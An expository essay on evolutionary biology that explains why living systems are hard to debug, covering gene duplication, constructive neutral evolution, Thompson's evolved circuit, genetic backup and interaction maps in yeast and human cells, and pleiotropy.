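Jacob's example, taken from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is the lung. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus, the tube that leads to the stomach. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so fish with pouches in the oesophagus did better, and the pouches gradually enlarged into lungs. The fish could eat and breathe at every stage. In humans, food and air still share part of the throat, which is why people choke. They share it because lungs evolved from the oesophagus, not because sharing it helps people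 breathe.

Tinkerers who face the same problem also tend to end up with different solutions. Octopus eyes and human eyes work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point toward the light in an octopus and away from it in a human. A catalogue of known parts, like the one that lets analysts recognise an adder on a new chip, is therefore less useful in biology. It still helps because living things also share a great deal, which Jacob stressed equally. Bacteria and whales build their proteins from the same twenty amino acids and run many of the same chemical reactions, so a biologist who has worked out one of these reactions in a bacterium already knows a lot about how it works in a whale.

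### Copies, reuse and layers

New genes often begin as copying errors. A cell duplicates a stretch of DNA, and its descendants carry two copies of a gene. While one copy does the old job, mutations can accumulate in the other and occasionally give its protein a new function. Duplication is a major source of new genes, but biologists have also found genes that arose from DNA that previously coded for no protein. Jacob therefore overstated his case when he argued that evolution had to work by altering existing genes, because the chance of a useful protein arising from a random string of amino acids was "practically zero".

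A duplicate gene can also become permanent without doing anything new. The ancestors of salmon doubled their whole genome 50 to 100 million years ago, and about half of the duplicated genes still have both copies (Stoltzfus 1999, *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*). Mutations that disable a spare copy do no harm, so they should have eliminated nearly all the spares within a few million years. It also seems unlikely that thousands of genes took on new functions at once.

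Stoltzfus proposed that both copies of a duplicated gene got worse. Suppose a cell needs 100 units of an enzyme and each copy supplies 100. One mutation reduces the first copy's output to 60, and another reduces the second's to 50. Neither mutation does harm, because the total is still 110, but the cell now needs both copies. In computer simulations by Stoltzfus and a colleague, roughly 10 to 30 per cent of duplicate pairs became necessary in this way within a few million generations.

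*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* recounts a case that Joseph Thornton's laboratory found in 2012. Fungi have a molecular pump that contains a ring of proteins, and the gene for one of those proteins duplicated. The ancestral protein can fill the positions of both its descendants in the ring. Each descendant has lost one of the surfaces that connected it to its neighbours, so the pump now needs both. Two mutations, one in each gene, were enough to reproduce the losses. Both proteins are essential only because neither fits in every position any more, but a biologist who found that both were essential might look for the special contribution of each. The paper also identifies at least eight independent duplications that seem to have followed the same course.

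Reuse links systems that an engineer would probably have kept separate. Blood clotting, inflammation and the complement system, which helps to destroy microbes, each involve a chain of about ten proteins, in which each protein activates the next by cutting it. Fragments from these cuts can become active in another chain or in an unrelated process. Jacob thought that biologists could generally not predict such links and had to discover the molecules one at a time. In a program, the equivalent would be one routine using another's discarded temporary values as input, a connection that a binary search for a fault could miss.

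New controls also accumulate on top of old ones. The lactose gene in *E. coli* has a fairly simple switch, but *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) lists many things that can affect a gene in a more complex cell. Proteins bind to nearby DNA, and distant stretches of DNA raise or lower the gene's activity. Chemical marks on the DNA also change the gene's activity, as does the winding of the DNA around other proteins. RNAs from elsewhere in the genome act at several stages between gene and protein. Frank calls such genomes "overwired" and doubts that any engineer would build a control system so hard to understand and adjust.

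Jacob compared the human brain to an old horse cart with a jet engine added. His comparison assumes that a new rational brain sits on top of an old emotional one. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that model, so gene regulation is a safer example of layering.

### Entrenchment and the spaghetti tower

Once later parts depend on an early one, changing the early part can break all of them. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this generative entrenchment. An entrenched part may survive because it works well, or only because too much else relies on it, as in Kamoun's example of the QWERTY keyboard.

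The genetic code is deeply entrenched. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons, each of which stands for an amino acid or a stop. If a codon suddenly changed its meaning, every protein whose gene contained it could change. Yet some mitochondria (the compartments that supply most of a complex cell's energy) use a slightly different code. In a model Stoltzfus describes, a bias in mutation first removes a codon from every gene, and the cell then loses the molecule that reads it. If a new molecule later reads that codon differently, the codon can return with a new meaning. So even an old and deeply entrenched part can change if everything that depends on it disappears first.

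The popular version of this idea on internet forums is the "spaghetti tower". Somebody builds part A, and somebody else later puts part B on top of it. Improving A might now break B, so the next person leaves A alone and adds part C. After many rounds, nobody can tell which early parts are safe to change. All structures have load-bearing parts, but in a spaghetti tower many of them became load-bearing by accident. People who use the term apply it to cells, bureaucracies and the code of large companies.

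The term is useful because it picks out the decision that makes the tangle grow, which is to add something rather than alter what is there, usually because adding looks safer. Biology has a similar asymmetry. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* notes that biological systems generally tolerate extra components better than the loss of existing ones. If software really does grow in the same way, the term's wide use also counts against treating the problem as peculiar to evolution.

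But the spaghetti tower is an illustration more than a theory. It includes no way to measure how much depends on a part, so nobody can use it to show that a particular cell is more tangled than a particular program. It also treats two different processes as one. A programmer leaves A alone because they expect that changing it will break B, whereas mutations alter A all the time, and the organisms in which B then breaks leave fewer descendants. Finally, it assumes that somebody had a reason for adding B, which need not be true in a cell.

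### A dependency without a benefit

In constructive neutral evolution, a system comes to need more parts even though the extra parts bring no advantage. Stoltzfus named the theory in 1999, and Michael Gray and colleagues brought it to a wider audience in 2010 under the phrase "irremediable complexity". The same group described an example from a bread mould in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity* (Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues, 2011). The example involves an intron, a stretch of RNA that must be removed before the rest of the molecule can work. Some introns fold into a shape that lets them cut themselves out.

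1. The mould's mitochondria contain such an intron. They also contain a protein with an unrelated job, which is to attach an amino acid to the small RNA that carries it.
2. The protein happens to stick to the intron as well. This changes nothing, because the intron can already remove itself.
3. A mutation weakens the intron's fold. Without the protein this would be harmful, but the protein holds the intron in shape, so the mutation has no effect on fitness. It can spread through the population by chance, a process called genetic drift.
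4. More mutations of this kind accumulate, and the intron can no longer fold by itself.
5. The mould now needs the protein to remove the intron, and selection eliminates mutations that stop the two from binding.

The mould has gained no new ability, but it now depends on one more protein. A knockout would correctly show that the protein is necessary for removing the intron. The protein did not take on this task because the mould benefited, though that would be the natural inference.

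This account is a reconstruction. Other researchers proposed that the intron became defective first and that the protein then evolved to compensate. Lukeš and colleagues reply that moulds with the defect would have been at a serious disadvantage until the protein evolved, so the defect was unlikely to spread unless the protein could already compensate for it.

The order of events is clearer in trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that include the cause of sleeping sickness. Many of their mitochondrial genes are missing letters, which the cell restores in the RNA copies. *Trypanosoma brucei* uses more than 1,000 short "guide" RNAs and more than 70 proteins to insert the letter U at 2,965 places and delete it at 318. A guide specifies the missing letters. If it arose as a copy of part of the gene, as Stoltzfus argued, the copying must have come before the loss, because a later copy would have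 lacked the same letters.

Stoltzfus also calculated why such a system grows. Let a guide cover *n* sites at which a letter could go missing, and let deletions be *r* times as common as insertions. After the first deletion, only an insertion at that exact place would make the gene independent again, while a deletion at any of the other *n* − 1 sites would make it more dependent. The second outcome is

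r(n − 1)

times as likely. With 12 sites and deletions four times as common as insertions, both at the low end of the ranges Stoltzfus considered, that is 44 times. In the long run each site is intact with probability 1/(r + 1), so the probability that all of them are intact is

1/(r + 1)ⁿ,

or about one in 244 million. Nothing favours complexity here except that there are many more ways to be dependent than to be independent.

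Lukeš and colleagues think that the same ratchet may have affected machines with obvious uses, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins. Bacterial ribosomes are about one-third protein and two-thirds RNA. Human mitochondria descend from bacteria, but in their ribosomes the proportions are roughly reversed. Proteins that happened to bind to the RNA could have allowed it to shrink until the ribosome could no longer work without them.

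The Evolution and Medicine Review objected that useless machinery reduces fitness, so selection should eventually simplify it. Whether it does depends on population size. Selection has little effect on a mutation that reduces fitness by much less than 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed. If Nₑ is 10,000, a mutation that reduces fitness by one part in 100,000 can spread by drift almost as if it were harmless. If Nₑ is 100 million, the same reduction is a thousand times 1/Nₑ, and selection will remove the mutation. Bacteria usually have much larger populations than organisms with more complex cells, which may be why the most extravagant examples of useless machinery come from those organisms.

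The objection limits the theory but does not refute it. How much of a cell arose this way is unsettled. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, bases the case on the process being possible, whether or not it is common. Lukeš and colleagues concede that the process is often difficult to distinguish from adaptation, and that a part that arose by accident may have become useful later.

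### Frank's paradox of robustness

Frank argues that protecting a system from the failure of its parts makes the parts worse. The body has several defences against cancer, including brakes on cell division and the self-destruction of damaged cells. If evolution adds another, the failure of an old defence matters less, so selection acts less strongly against mutations that weaken it. Over time, the old defences decay. The system is now more complex, and it cannot easily go back, because removing the new defence would expose the body to more cancer than before that defence evolved.

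This resembles constructive neutral evolution, but the decay need not come from drift. Selection can favour a sloppier part if it uses fewer resources. Frank's best example comes from engineering. Computer makers used to pay for very reliable hard drives. They then began to spread data across arrays of drives, with enough duplication to survive the loss of one. Because a failure now mattered little, they could buy cheaper drives that failed more often.

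Frank admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because biologists would have to trace both the arrival of a protection and the later decay of what it protected. His logic is persuasive, but the disk example shows only that it works where people make the choices. Decay alone also need not make a system obscure, since a disk array can still be understood from its manual. But if the body's defences have decayed as Frank suggests, some disease will resemble Lazebnik's mistuned radio, in which no single part is faulty.

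### Thompson's circuit

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) of the University of Sussex used a process like natural selection to build an electronic circuit on a real chip. The chip was made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer could reset. The circuit could use a 10 by 10 corner of these cells, which a string of 1,800 bits fully specified. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while each cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times longer.

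Thompson began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It kept the best string unchanged and bred the next generation's other 49 from the current 50, favouring high scorers, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Earlier attempts had failed because the scoring only registered whether the output was above or below a threshold. Like the fish with its pouches, the circuit could evolve only if small changes helped along the way.

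The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 1,400, the output was usually high for one tone and low for the other, though the waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared at about generation 4,100. The whole run took two to three weeks.

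Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing every route that led to the output eliminated about half of them. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did not affect performance. This method closely resembles a knockout experiment, and it had a problem that biologists would recognise. Some cells had so little influence that disabling any one made no measurable difference, but disabling all of them clearly did. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

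Only 32 cells were necessary, and a few of them had no connected path to the output. Disabling one of these few severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the run, but began to falter when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7 per cent, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

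Later probing explained much of this. The unconnected cells lie beside the path of important signals and seem to fine-tune the signals' delays. The investigators also worked out how most of the circuit turns a small initial difference into a steady output, but they could not find the source of that difference. Activity in the circuit stops almost as soon as a pulse begins, yet when the pulse ends, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced this behavior.

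The 6502's wiring list was enough to run Donkey Kong, but an equally complete wiring diagram of Thompson's 32-cell circuit was not enough even to reproduce what the circuit did. Much of this difference comes from the absence of a plan, and much from the freedom Thompson allowed; size and missing records can't explain it. Digital designers follow timing rules so that they can treat transistors as simple switches, and Thompson deliberately left those rules out. Living cells don't follow them either, but they must survive changes in temperature and chemical surroundings, which should eliminate some of the most fragile mechanisms. Thompson hoped to apply the same pressure to circuits by testing every candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures.

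## Backup and compensation: why removing a part may show nothing

When Thompson disabled cells in his evolved circuit one at a time, some seemed to have no function. Biologists often get the same result when they delete a gene: the organism grows as well as before, so the gene seems to have no function.

A gene may matter even if removing it has no visible effect. The test may not have required the gene, as with many of the 6502's transistors, or the gene may have been doing something important that another part of the cell took over after its removal. A biologist can deal with an unsuitable test by changing the growth conditions, but exposing a backup usually means removing both the gene and its backup, and nobody has a list of which parts back up which others.

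### Copies, substitutes and rerouting

The simplest kind of backup is redundancy, where identical or nearly identical parts can do the same job. In cells, these parts are mostly duplicated genes. If one copy fails, the other still supplies the protein, though *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* notes that copies may lose this ability as they diverge.

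Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts or arrangements to produce the same result. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally introduced the term for cells in 2001, according to *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology*. Baker's yeast, for example, can make the amino acid tryptophan with a series of enzymes, or import it from its food through a protein in the cell membrane. The enzymes and the importer are structurally unrelated, but a strain that has lost one of the enzymes still grows if its food contains plenty of tryptophan. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, point out that such strains fail at low temperatures, where yeast has less of its main importer and so can't make up for the missing enzyme.

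Compensation can also come from parts that cannot do the lost job. Suppose a cell needs three jobs done and has four proteins, each able to do one job at a time.

| Protein | Jobs it can do | Job it normally does | Job after the loss of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | – |
| B | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | none | 3 |

When A disappears, B moves to job 1, C moves to job 2 and D takes over job 3. D can't do A's job, but its spare capacity keeps the cell alive. Biologists call this rerouting distributed robustness. *Networked buffering* compares simulated systems that have overlapping parts with simulated systems that have plain copies. The overlapping systems withstood damage better when adjustments could spread through the whole network, but did no better than the copies when only the parts directly related to a lost function could adjust.

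Some authors use the terms differently, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* treats "distributed robustness" as another name for degeneracy. The two are related, since the chain in the table depends on B and C each overlapping with a neighbour. But an investigator may find one particular protein that substitutes for a tryptophan enzyme in yeast, whereas the substitute for A is a rearrangement of all the other parts.

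In the table, the cell survives the loss of any one protein and dies if it loses any two. Four identical proteins, each able to do any of the three jobs, would give the same results. So deletion experiments can show that a backup exists without showing what kind it is.

### Deleting every gene in yeast

A consortium of laboratories deleted the genes of baker's yeast one at a time, and Giaever, Chu and colleagues described the resulting collection in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (2002). In each strain they replaced one gene, from its start signal to its stop signal, with a marker gene flanked by two short DNA sequences that were unique to that strain and served as bar codes. The researchers could then grow thousands of strains together in one flask, take samples over several generations and measure how much of each bar code remained. The more a strain needed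 its missing gene, the faster its bar code became rare.

Of the 5,916 genes they deleted, 1,105, or 18.7 per cent, were essential for growth in a rich medium containing glucose. About 15 per cent of the surviving strains grew slowly, at 12 to 90 per cent of the normal rate. The other deletions, roughly seven in ten, had no visible effect on growth.

The effects of the deletions depended on the growth medium. In alkaline medium, 128 deletions slowed growth, and 100 of these strains were sensitive only to that stress. Biologists had studied for decades how yeast uses the sugar galactose, but the screen still found ten genes not previously known to matter for it (in one case, the deletion had probably damaged a neighbouring gene instead). By 2008, researchers had put the deletion strains through 1,144 chemical and environmental tests, and 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth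 in at least one. Whether a gene is dispensable therefore depends partly on the conditions tested, and for the same reason a "minimal" cell is minimal only under stated conditions.

The 97 per cent figure needs some care, because a thousand tests will usually produce some apparent effects by chance. Turco and colleagues collected 14,495 published screens of the same yeast strains and counted an effect as strong if it lay more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain in that screen. Virtually every gene had at least one strong effect, but the median gene had one in only 0.6 per cent of screens, and the tenth of genes with the fewest had one in under 0.3 per cent. If the measurements were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, about 0.27 per cent would fall that far out. The real distributions varied in shape, so the comparison is rough. Still, for the genes with the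 fewest strong effects, the claim that every gene matters somewhere may rest largely on the number of tests.

Giaever and colleagues found that 8.5 per cent of the non-essential genes had a close relative elsewhere in the genome, compared with 1 per cent of the essential ones. We would expect that difference if one duplicate can compensate for the loss of another. But more than nine in ten non-essential genes had no such relative, so duplicates this close can't account for most of the dispensable genes. The collection leaves out some of the best candidates for this kind of backup, including three sodium pump genes that were too alike to target separately. The consortium dropped 96 genes in all for such reasons, but counting all of them as non-essential duplicates would raise the share only to about a tenth. A looser definition of "relative" would raise it further.

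Recognisable duplicates are also often poor substitutes. Yeast has two versions of an enzyme for making glycerol, which helps it survive in concentrated solutions. Deleting *GPD1* reduced growth in concentrated sorbitol, but deleting *GPD2* did not. Giaever and Nislow (2014) recall in *The Yeast Deletion Collection* that, even before the consortium finished, smaller surveys had found many duplicate pairs in which disabling one member had a different effect from disabling the other.

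This leaves plenty of room for substitutes and rerouting. Andreas Wagner reviewed the evidence in 2005 and thought that distributed robustness was at least as important as duplicate genes across the whole genome. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* goes further and attributes most of the compensation in yeast to unrelated genes. *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that other researchers have challenged this ranking. The ranking may never be very meaningful, because it depends on how similar two genes must be to count as duplicates, and because some removals have no visible effect for reasons other than compensation.

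Genes whose deletion has no visible effect may still be active, and the clearest evidence comes from comparing deletions with gene activity. Giaever and colleagues found that yeast needed few of the genes whose activity rose significantly under a given condition for its best growth there. The share was under 7 per cent in galactose, 3 per cent in alkaline medium, 0.88 per cent in salt and 0.34 per cent in sorbitol. The researchers had expected yeast to need the genes from which it made much more RNA, and they called the result "quite surprising". Yeast may respond to many kinds of stress by switching on a broad set of genes of which it needs only a few, so some of the extra RNA may be wasted. Whatever the reason, measuring gene activity alone would produce an almost entirely different list of important genes from measuring knockouts alone.

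### What two deletions do together

To find backups, biologists delete two genes at once and compare the result with what the single deletions predict. If the double deletion does more or less harm than predicted, the genes have a genetic interaction. The usual measure is

ε = W_ab − W_a · W_b,

where W_a and W_b are the fitnesses of the two single mutants and W_ab is the fitness of the double mutant, each relative to a normal strain with a fitness of 1. In these experiments, fitness usually means how fast a colony grows.

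Suppose that deleting gene *a* gives a fitness of 0.95 and deleting gene *b* gives 0.90. If the two deletions act independently, the second should reduce growth to 90 per cent of whatever the first left, so the expected fitness is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If the double mutant actually has a fitness of 0.20, then

ε = 0.20 − 0.855 = −0.655.

Deleting either of two genes alone can look almost harmless, even when deleting both nearly stops growth. Biologists call a pair of genes synthetic lethal if the organism survives losing either one but dies when it loses both.

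Multiplying the fitnesses is a reasonable choice, though not the only one. For mild defects the choice hardly matters, since adding the losses (5 and 10 per cent) would have predicted 0.85 instead of 0.855. For severe defects the difference is large. If two deletions have fitnesses of 0.5 and 0.4, multiplying gives an expected fitness of 0.2, while adding the losses gives −0.1, which is impossible.

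Interactions can also be positive. If two proteins belong to the same non-essential machine and deleting either reduces fitness to 0.7, the formula predicts 0.49 for the double mutant. But the machine stops working once one protein is missing, so removing the other may not reduce fitness further. The double mutant's fitness then stays at 0.7, and ε is 0.21.

### Twenty-three million double mutants

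Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which make about 18 million pairs (6,000 × 5,999 / 2). In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues tested most of these pairs by having robots cross mutant strains and measuring the colonies that grew. Yeast dies without its essential genes, so the researchers used versions of those genes that work only partly at a raised temperature. They made more than 23 million double mutants from 5,416 genes. This is more than the number of pairs because they tested some genes in several mutant versions.

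About 550,000 of the gene pairs tested had negative interactions and 350,000 had positive ones. Only about 1,000 yeast genes are essential on their own in standard conditions, but another 3,300 or so become essential when a particular other gene is missing. This strongly supports the premise that parts of a cell cover for one another. However, most pairs behaved roughly as the multiplication predicts, which limits how tangled the cell can be. The average gene had negative interactions with about 2 per cent of the genes tested and positive ones with about 1 per cent.

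Biologists can also use the map to guess what an unknown gene does from its interactions, because genes that work together tend to interact with the same other genes. One uncharacterised gene shared many interactions with genes that help to trim and finish RNA molecules. Costanzo and colleagues tested mutants of that gene and found that they did finish their RNA poorly.

However, a negative interaction does not always mean that one gene backs up the other. Among essential genes, 63 per cent of the pairs whose proteins belong to the same complex (a group of proteins that work as one machine) interacted negatively. These proteins do not replace each other. The researchers had weakened two parts of one indispensable machine, which worked worse with two weak parts than with one. *Mapping the genetic landscape of human cells* describes a less direct case. When cells accumulate a certain intermediate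 in the production of cholesterol, they run short of the building blocks of DNA, which damages their DNA as they copy it. Such cells die if they also lack a particular repair pathway. That pathway repairs the damage caused by the first fault, but it does not make cholesterol or do anything similar.

So the map shows which losses a cell cannot survive or tolerate together, but researchers still have to work out why in each case. Only 43 per cent of the negative interactions between non-essential yeast genes linked genes in the same complex, process or compartment of the cell. Distributed robustness could explain many of the others, but so could chains of damage like the one from cholesterol to DNA.

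### Triples, and human cells

About 1,000 of the yeast genes had few interactions with anything. Some may matter only in conditions that the researchers did not test. Others may have more than one backup. Suppose any one of three proteins is enough for some vital job. Every single deletion and every double deletion then has a fitness of 1, all the pairwise values of ε are zero, and only the triple deletion is fatal. To detect such cases, Elena Kuzmin and colleagues measured what remains after subtracting everything the singles and pairs predict:

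ε_abc = W_abc − W_a W_b W_c − ε_ab W_c − ε_ac W_b − ε_bc W_a.

In the example, this is 0 − 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = −1, the whole effect.

Six thousand genes make about 36 billion triples, so testing them all would take about 1,560 projects the size of the double-deletion map. Kuzmin and colleagues measured 195,666 triples in one study and reported 3,196 negative three-way interactions. In another, they measured 256,861 triples and reported 2,466. Together, the two studies covered about one in 80,000 triples. The interaction counts depend on the formula used to calculate them, which mixes multiplication with subtraction. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalyses the same yeast data with a measure that multiplies throughout, because the two measures sometimes differ in which triples they classify as interacting.

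Researchers can avoid testing most of the 36 billion combinations if they already suspect that one gene backs up another. *SCS3* and *YFT2* are related yeast genes that seem to share a function connected with storing fat. *SCS3 and YFT2 Link Transcription of Phospholipid Biosynthetic Genes to ER Stress* describes deleting both and combining the double deletion with more than 4,000 others to find what depends on that function. This works only if researchers guess the starting pair correctly. Interactions can also involve more than three genes. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual colony shape in yeast to five places in the genome, each with a gene whose deletion made the shape disappear. There are about 65 million billion possible sets of five yeast genes, and the researchers found this one by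 breeding and sequencing instead of by trying combinations.

*Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) begins the same kind of map for human cells. The researchers used CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, on a cell line with a single copy of most genes, so one cut is usually enough to disable a gene. Disabling a single gene changed the cells' growth for only about 22 per cent of the 17,724 genes tested. The researchers then took cells that each lacked one of 222 genes and disabled the other genes one at a time. They tested about 4 million pairs of genes and found about 89,000 interactions.

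The proportion of silent genes is about the same as in yeast, but it is weaker evidence of backup, because a cell line growing in a dish has no use for most of the human genome's instructions for nerves, muscle and bone. The map covers only about 2.5 per cent of possible gene pairs. In AlphaGalileo's *Understanding How Genes Interact*, Maximilian Billmann accepts that researchers cannot measure every pair and will have to predict the promising ones.

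Billmann also describes seemingly dispensable genes as part of a system "that evolution has built to make a cell more robust", but the results do not show that evolution built it for this purpose. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* lists two other possible origins: tolerance of mutations may be a by-product of some other adaptation, or it may have no adaptive cause. Yeast's tryptophan importer fits the by-product explanation quite well. Importing tryptophan is useful whenever food contains it, and protection against a broken enzyme is a side effect.

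### When the cell responds to the damage

In the examples so far, the backup was mostly in place before the gene was lost. Cells can also react to a loss by increasing the activity of another gene. Sometimes this happens through ordinary regulation: a shortage of some product leads the cell to make more of the enzymes that produce it. In transcriptional adaptation, the damaged gene's own RNA triggers the increase.

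1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in a gene. The cell still copies the gene into RNA, but the RNA can no longer give a complete protein.
2. The cell's quality control recognises the faulty RNA and breaks it down.
3. Through steps that biologists have only partly worked out, the breakdown increases the activity of genes with similar sequences, which are often relatives of the damaged gene.
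4. If the relatives' proteins are similar enough, they do some of the missing protein's work.

Because the RNA triggers the compensation, a larger deletion can change the result. If researchers remove so much of the gene that the cell makes no RNA from it, the related genes stay at their normal level of activity and the organism may be worse off, even though the protein is missing in both cases.

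Compensation explains some disagreements between knockouts and knockdowns, experiments that reduce a gene's activity without altering the gene. In zebrafish, blocking the RNA of the gene *egfl7* severely disturbs the growth of blood vessels, while fish with a disabling mutation in the same gene mostly develop normally. Related genes are more active in the mutants, but not in the knockdown fish. Without comparing the activity of these genes, a biologist would probably conclude that the knockdown chemical had harmed the fish in some unrelated way. That does happen, so biologists can't tell from a disagreement alone which method is misleading. A knockdown may also show no effect because it leaves enough of the protein for the cell to manage.

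Transcriptional adaptation cannot explain the silent yeast strains, because the consortium removed the whole coding sequence and left no faulty RNA to break down. The strains could instead adjust through new mutations. If a deletion slows growth, any cell that acquires a mutation that offsets the damage will outgrow the others, and after enough generations the strain differs from normal yeast by more than one gene. Giaever and Nislow describe evidence of such mutations and recommend testing a population of cells instead of the descendants of one. The effect on the collection seems to be small, since Turco and colleagues estimate that secondary mutations raise the risk of linking a gene to the wrong function by no more than 3 per cent.

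Researchers now sometimes choose to partly reduce a gene's activity rather than remove the gene. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* maps all 149,878 pairs among 548 human DNA repair genes. Cutting the genes with CRISPR would have damaged the DNA and triggered the response under study, so the researchers used a version of CRISPR that lowers a gene's activity without cutting. This method also let them include essential genes, which they could weaken without killing the cell.

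### Backup that engineers can switch off

Engineers also build in backup, and it hides faults in much the same way. The disk arrays in Frank's example keep working when one disk fails, but they also report the failure, and a technician can remove a disk to test the protection. Hospitals likewise test their emergency generators by temporarily disconnecting the mains, which they can do because they know where the switch is and what the generator is supposed to power.

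Degeneracy does not prevent this kind of testing either. *Degeneracy*, a paper on how evolved systems stay both robust and adaptable, suggests that engineers use degeneracy as a design principle, and aircraft makers already use something like it. Some airliners carry flight-control computers that run different programs written by separate teams, so that one programming mistake is unlikely to disable them all. Those programs overlap as thoroughly as a yeast cell's two sources of tryptophan, but engineers know which computers can take over from which, and can turn any of them off.

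Even a system that people made can be awkward to test without such records. When researchers disable a component of a language model, for example, later parts of the model can partly compensate for it. Biologists have to discover both the backups and how to switch them off. The yeast map is the most complete attempt so far, but it covers only pairs of genes in one strain under one set of conditions.

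## Parts with many functions: why one change has many effects

A gene's function is hard to infer when losing the gene changes nothing, and also when losing it changes six traits at once. In the second case, the gene might have six jobs, one job that six parts of the body rely on, or one job whose failure has six consequences. The influence of one gene on several traits is called pleiotropy, and the argument that cells are hard to debug depends on pleiotropy being common.

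### Three sources of many effects

Some proteins do several unrelated things. In bread mould, for example, a protein that attaches an amino acid to an RNA also holds an intron in shape, and a mutation could destroy either ability and leave the other intact.

Other proteins do one thing in several places. In the brain, a transporter protein removes the signalling chemical serotonin from the space around nerve cells. The same protein takes up serotonin in blood platelets and the gut, so a drug that blocks it to treat depression can also cause nausea or make bleeding more likely. Large programs such as Linux also have shared routines that do the same job in several places, so changing one can affect every part of the program that uses it.

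A protein may also do one thing in one place and still affect other parts of the body. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* gives the classic example of phenylketonuria, a disease in which a defect in one gene causes symptoms ranging from lighter skin to mental disorders. The gene's enzyme works mainly in the liver, where it turns the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine, which the body needs to make skin pigment. When the enzyme is defective, phenylalanine builds up and harms the developing brain. Few people would guess from the symptoms that one liver reaction connects them. A diet low in phenylalanine, begun soon after birth, prevents most of the brain damage.

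A fault with many effects can have a simple remedy if the effects all pass through one step. If a protein has two unrelated functions, no such step exists, and a drug that blocks the protein to stop one function will usually interfere with the other. A knockout experiment produces a list of altered traits in either case, and a biologist cannot tell from the list alone which case it is.

### Counting the traits

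Biologists measure pleiotropy in different ways, which may not agree. *The Effect of Developmental Pleiotropy on the Evolution of Insect Immune Genes* lists several: the number of other proteins a gene's protein binds to, the number of tissues or life stages in which the gene is active, and the number of separate components of fitness it affects. The first two are easy to collect for thousands of genes, but they show only where a gene could have an effect.

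A zebrafish study, *Developmental and tissue expression breadth define distinct but overlapping classes* (2026), counted the tissues and structures that researchers had reported as abnormal after disturbing each gene. Genes active throughout development affected more structures than genes with the most restricted activity, but not significantly more than an intermediate group. Only about a fifth of the roughly 22,600 genes had any recorded effect, so the data partly reflect which genes people have chosen to study.

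Missing data also make genes look more specialised than they are. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* points out that researchers don't count traits they haven't measured, and that they class a gene as pleiotropic only if at least two of its effects are large enough to detect. Suppose a gene slightly affects two traits, and a study has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each effect. The study will find both effects only 9 per cent of the time and exactly one of them 42 per cent of the time. Studies can also overcount effects. A survey that lists height, arm length and leg length separately may count one effect on growth three times.

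For humans, *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) combines records of inherited disorders and mouse mutations with genetic associations from UK Biobank and FinnGen, two large collections of volunteers' DNA and health data. These sources capture different kinds of genetic change. A mutation behind an inherited disorder may destroy a protein, while a common variant often changes only how much of it a cell makes.

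The yeast deletion strains are easier to interpret, because each strain lacks a whole gene. The median gene had a strong effect in only 0.6 per cent of the screens that Turco and colleagues collected, but that is still about 87 screens. Noise alone might produce about 39, and many of the screens tested similar conditions. Most yeast genes therefore seem to have strong effects on only a small part of what biologists have measured, but often on more than one trait. The dispute over whether pleiotropy is pervasive or restricted is mostly about whether weaker effects are large enough to matter.

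### The omnigenic model

In genome-wide association studies, researchers compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are slightly more common in those with a particular disease or trait. As *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* (2026) recounts, these variants are spread over a very large fraction of the genes active in the relevant tissue. If a disease came from a few faulty pathways, the variants should cluster in the genes of those pathways. To explain the spread, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017 that variants with weak effects are nearly everywhere in the genome.

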